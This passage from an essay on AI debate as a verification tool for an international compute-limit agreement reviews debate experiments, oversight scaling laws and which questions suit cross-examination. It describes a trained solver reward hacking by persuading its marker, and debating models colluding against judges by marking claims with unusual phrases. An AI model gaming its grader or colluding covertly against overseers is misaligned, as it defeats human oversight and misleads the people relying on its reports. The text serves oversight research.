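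*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) improves on this with a protocol in which honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. The earlier proof showed only that every dishonest strategy has some winning reply, which might depend on that strategy in a complicated way. The new guarantee also covers each individual question, which matters to B because debaters that were honest on all but a small fraction of questions could still lie about the one data centre that determines whether A has complied.

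The same work also shows that any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box, using people's verdicts without access to how they reach them, needs on the order of *ρ*<sup>*d*</sup> verdicts to find a flawed claim. Roughly, *ρ* measures how easily changes in the smaller claims reverse the answer, and *d* is the number of levels in the argument. If *ρ* is 3, an argument with five levels needs about 240 verdicts and one with ten levels needs about 59,000. A and B should therefore write rules that produce arguments with few levels.

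### Experiments with weaker judges

Khan and colleagues ran the best-known early experiment in 2024. Two AI models debated the answer to a question about a story that they had read and the judge had not. After the debates, AI judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without help. The same year, Kenton and others at Google DeepMind tried debate on mathematics, coding and logic problems that the judge could see in full. Debate helped much less there, and according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, it was not significantly better than having the weak judge answer alone. Some of the gain in the first experiment probably came from debaters quoting passages that the judge could not otherwise see.

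More recent experiments have tested which judges benefit. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for tests on ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know well. In the debates, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one, in three short turns each. For comparison, some judges heard only one copy, which defended either the true or the false statement.

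| Judge and method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| One person, debate | 41% | 58% |
| One person, a single AI adviser | 51% | 49% |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% |

People clearly did better after a debate, but 58% is not far above the 50% they would get by guessing. The drop in accuracy for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance, and in most settings AI judges did not improve as people did. When similar AI judges discussed a case as a group, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones, although this reversed in groups of different models. A panel of AI judges for A and B should therefore include models from several developers.

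In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed solutions to programming and logic problems, another copy of it criticised them, and a weaker model judged whether they were right. The critic helped in three of the five combinations tested, mostly by making the judge accept fewer wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising right and wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's objections without checking them. Almost all of the benefit came from the first objection, and later replies made no measurable difference.

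Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but the result suggests a test B could run before any inspection. B would have its model and the proposed judge mark the same answers. If B's model does no better than the judge, adding it as an examiner is unlikely to help.

Training can make debaters more effective, or it can teach them to fool the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems while a weaker model marked its answers. When the solver trained alone, it learned to persuade the marker, so its marks rose while its accuracy fell. When the solver trained against a critic that gained whatever marks it lost, the marker stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% when a program checked its answers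 against the correct ones.

In early trials without a word limit, however, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won on almost every problem, so it must have defeated many correct solutions. A would fear that B's model could likewise learn to make honest reports look dishonest. Kenton and colleagues solved the problem by limiting the critic to 150 words, although this also prevents it from explaining a complicated fault.

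### When the examiner is the weaker model

In the experiments by Carro, Elasky and Kenton and their colleagues, the two debaters were copies of one model, and only the judge was weaker. B's own model, by contrast, would be weaker than the one it questions. The closest evidence comes from *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which studied contests between overseers and stronger AI systems. It measured ability on the Elo scale from chess, where a player with a 400-point lead wins about ten games out of eleven.

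"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" estimates how often a chain of trusted models, each helping to check a slightly stronger one, would succeed when the strongest is 400 Elo points ahead of the first overseer. The estimate is 51.7% for debate and 10% for finding backdoors in code. On one of the question sets used for debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. The overseer in these debates was the judge, so the results do not show what happens when one debater is weaker than the other.

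The Elo formula can give a rough idea. Suppose telling the truth is worth *t* points in a debate, and A's model is *g* points ahead of B's. The truth helps A's model if its report is honest and B's model if the report is false:

P(A's model wins | honest) = 1 / [1 + 10<sup>−(*g* + *t*)/400</sup>]

P(A's model wins | lying) = 1 / [1 + 10<sup>−(*g* − *t*)/400</sup>]

The table sets *t* at 400, which is a guess. As before, B starts out 62.5% sure that the inspector is honest and needs to be about 88% sure.

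| Lead of A's model | Honest report wins | False report wins | B's belief in honesty if A's model wins | B's belief if its own model wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 9% | 94% | 14% |
| 200 | 97% | 24% | 87% | 6% |
| 400 | 99% | 50% | 77% | 3% |
| 800 | 99.9% | 91% | 65% | 2% |

A weak examiner is better at supporting an accusation against A than at clearing A. As A's model gets further ahead of B's, B learns less when A's model wins, because it would probably have won even with a lie, but a win for B's model becomes more convincing, because a weaker model would rarely beat an honest opponent.

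B could ask for an advantage to compensate for A's lead, such as more time for its model or the right to speak last. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that judges favoured the second speaker. It also found that models argue more persuasively for views they hold, which suggests that honesty may give a debater some advantage. But the questions were matters of opinion, so the study could not measure whether judges reached the truth.

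The models could also work through their disagreements together. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared this with debate, using judges of different ability. The weakest judges did 6.3% better on average when the models cooperated, but stronger judges did about 3% to 4% worse. The method is risky for B because a more capable, deceptive model could persuade B's model to agree.

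### When competition brings out the truth

In 1986, the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts analyzed when a decision-maker can rely on people who have a stake in the decision. They assumed that these people may withhold facts or be vague, but cannot say anything provably false.

A sceptical judge may not need competition. Suppose A has 6,000 chips and tells the judge only that it has "at most 10,000". The judge assumes 10,000, because A would gain by proving a smaller number if it could. A therefore has a reason to prove that it has 6,000. This works if the judge knows what A wants and what A can prove.

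Competition can help a judge who knows less than the parties do, but only if the parties' interests are opposed enough. Whenever the judge is about to make a mistake, at least one party must prefer the right decision and be able to produce the missing fact. For example, if A's model omits a delivery of chips from its account, B benefits if its own model mentions it.

B's model can do so only if it has information about the delivery. Both models therefore need to read the complete records, and the judge needs to be able to check every quotation against the original. If B's model gets only the documents A's model selected, it can point out contradictions among them but will not detect what is missing. A sealed room would help, because both models could read all the records there and show the judge only the disputed lines.

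A and B also need a judge that both accept. For a calculation, the judge can be a small program that each has examined. For an argument, B's own officials could judge, since they must decide whether to keep to the limit. If the two governments want to convince other countries, they will need a mixed panel. They should choose its members before the dispute begins, or each will look for people who already agree with it.

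Cross-examination, like comparing separately trained inspectors, fails when both sides want to hide the same fact, even if their AIs argue vigorously about everything else. Other countries could reduce this risk by sending their own examiners.

The models might also cooperate against the people who use them. Engels and colleagues assumed the debaters would really oppose each other, but warned that advanced systems might work together to deceive the judge. Two models might do this if both wanted to avoid new restrictions on AI, for example. One could use an unusual phrase to mark a claim the other should not challenge, so they would not need a secret channel.

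Using models from rival developers makes secret cooperation between them less likely, but doesn't rule it out. A simple program could reword every message before passing it on, which should remove many of the hidden marks that A's model might use to tell B's which claims are false. The organisers could also change figures in A's arguments and see whether B's model objects. If it noticed all 30 of 30 changes, they could be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 10% of such errors. But if the models were cooperating, B's might still ignore the false claims that A's had marked.

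A debate can also do harm even if the judge reaches the right decision. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a guarantee about the disputed claim does not cover the debate's other effects. For example, A's model might tell the truth about a data centre while its questions draw out facts about B's chip supply.

### Which questions suit the method

| Question | What could settle it | How well the method fits |
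|---|---|---|
| Did the agreed program produce this result? | Repeating one step | Very well |
| Do the logs show a training run above the limit? | The relevant log entry | Well, if both models can read all the logs |
| Does this program contain a backdoor? | An input that sets it off | Well for proving that it does, badly for proving that it does not |
| Does an update count as a new model? | Agreed definitions and examples | Fairly well if the rules are precise |
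| Will A break the limit next year? | Only what happens next year | Badly |
| Why did A build this site? | Perhaps a document or a witness | Badly |
| What is A doing at a secret site? | Evidence that A will not show | Badly |

The method works best when the judge can see the loser's mistake. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, for example, critics of a proposed program could give an input on which it failed, and the judge could work through that input.

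Forecasts can't be checked at the time of the debate, so the judge has to decide which model sounds more reasonable, and this favours the more persuasive one. A and B could have both models write down probabilities for many small events, such as next month's power use at each site, and score them later. This would show which model forecasts such events better, but a model could build up an excellent record this way and lie only about whether A plans to leave the agreement.

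Intentions are harder still, because the people who ordered a site may have had several reasons or may have changed their minds. A's model may not have information about those reasons, in which case even an honest answer would be a guess. The negotiators can avoid some of these disputes by limiting what a country may build or run, whatever the stated purpose.

Secrets complicate cross-examination because A may have a legitimate reason to refuse a question. If the judge treats every refusal as an admission, B can ask about military sites until A has to reveal something or lose. But A can refuse the one question that matters if there is no penalty for refusing. The two sides could allow each other a small, fixed number of refusals and let a human inspector examine those subjects under separate rules. They would have to agree on the number before questioning began.
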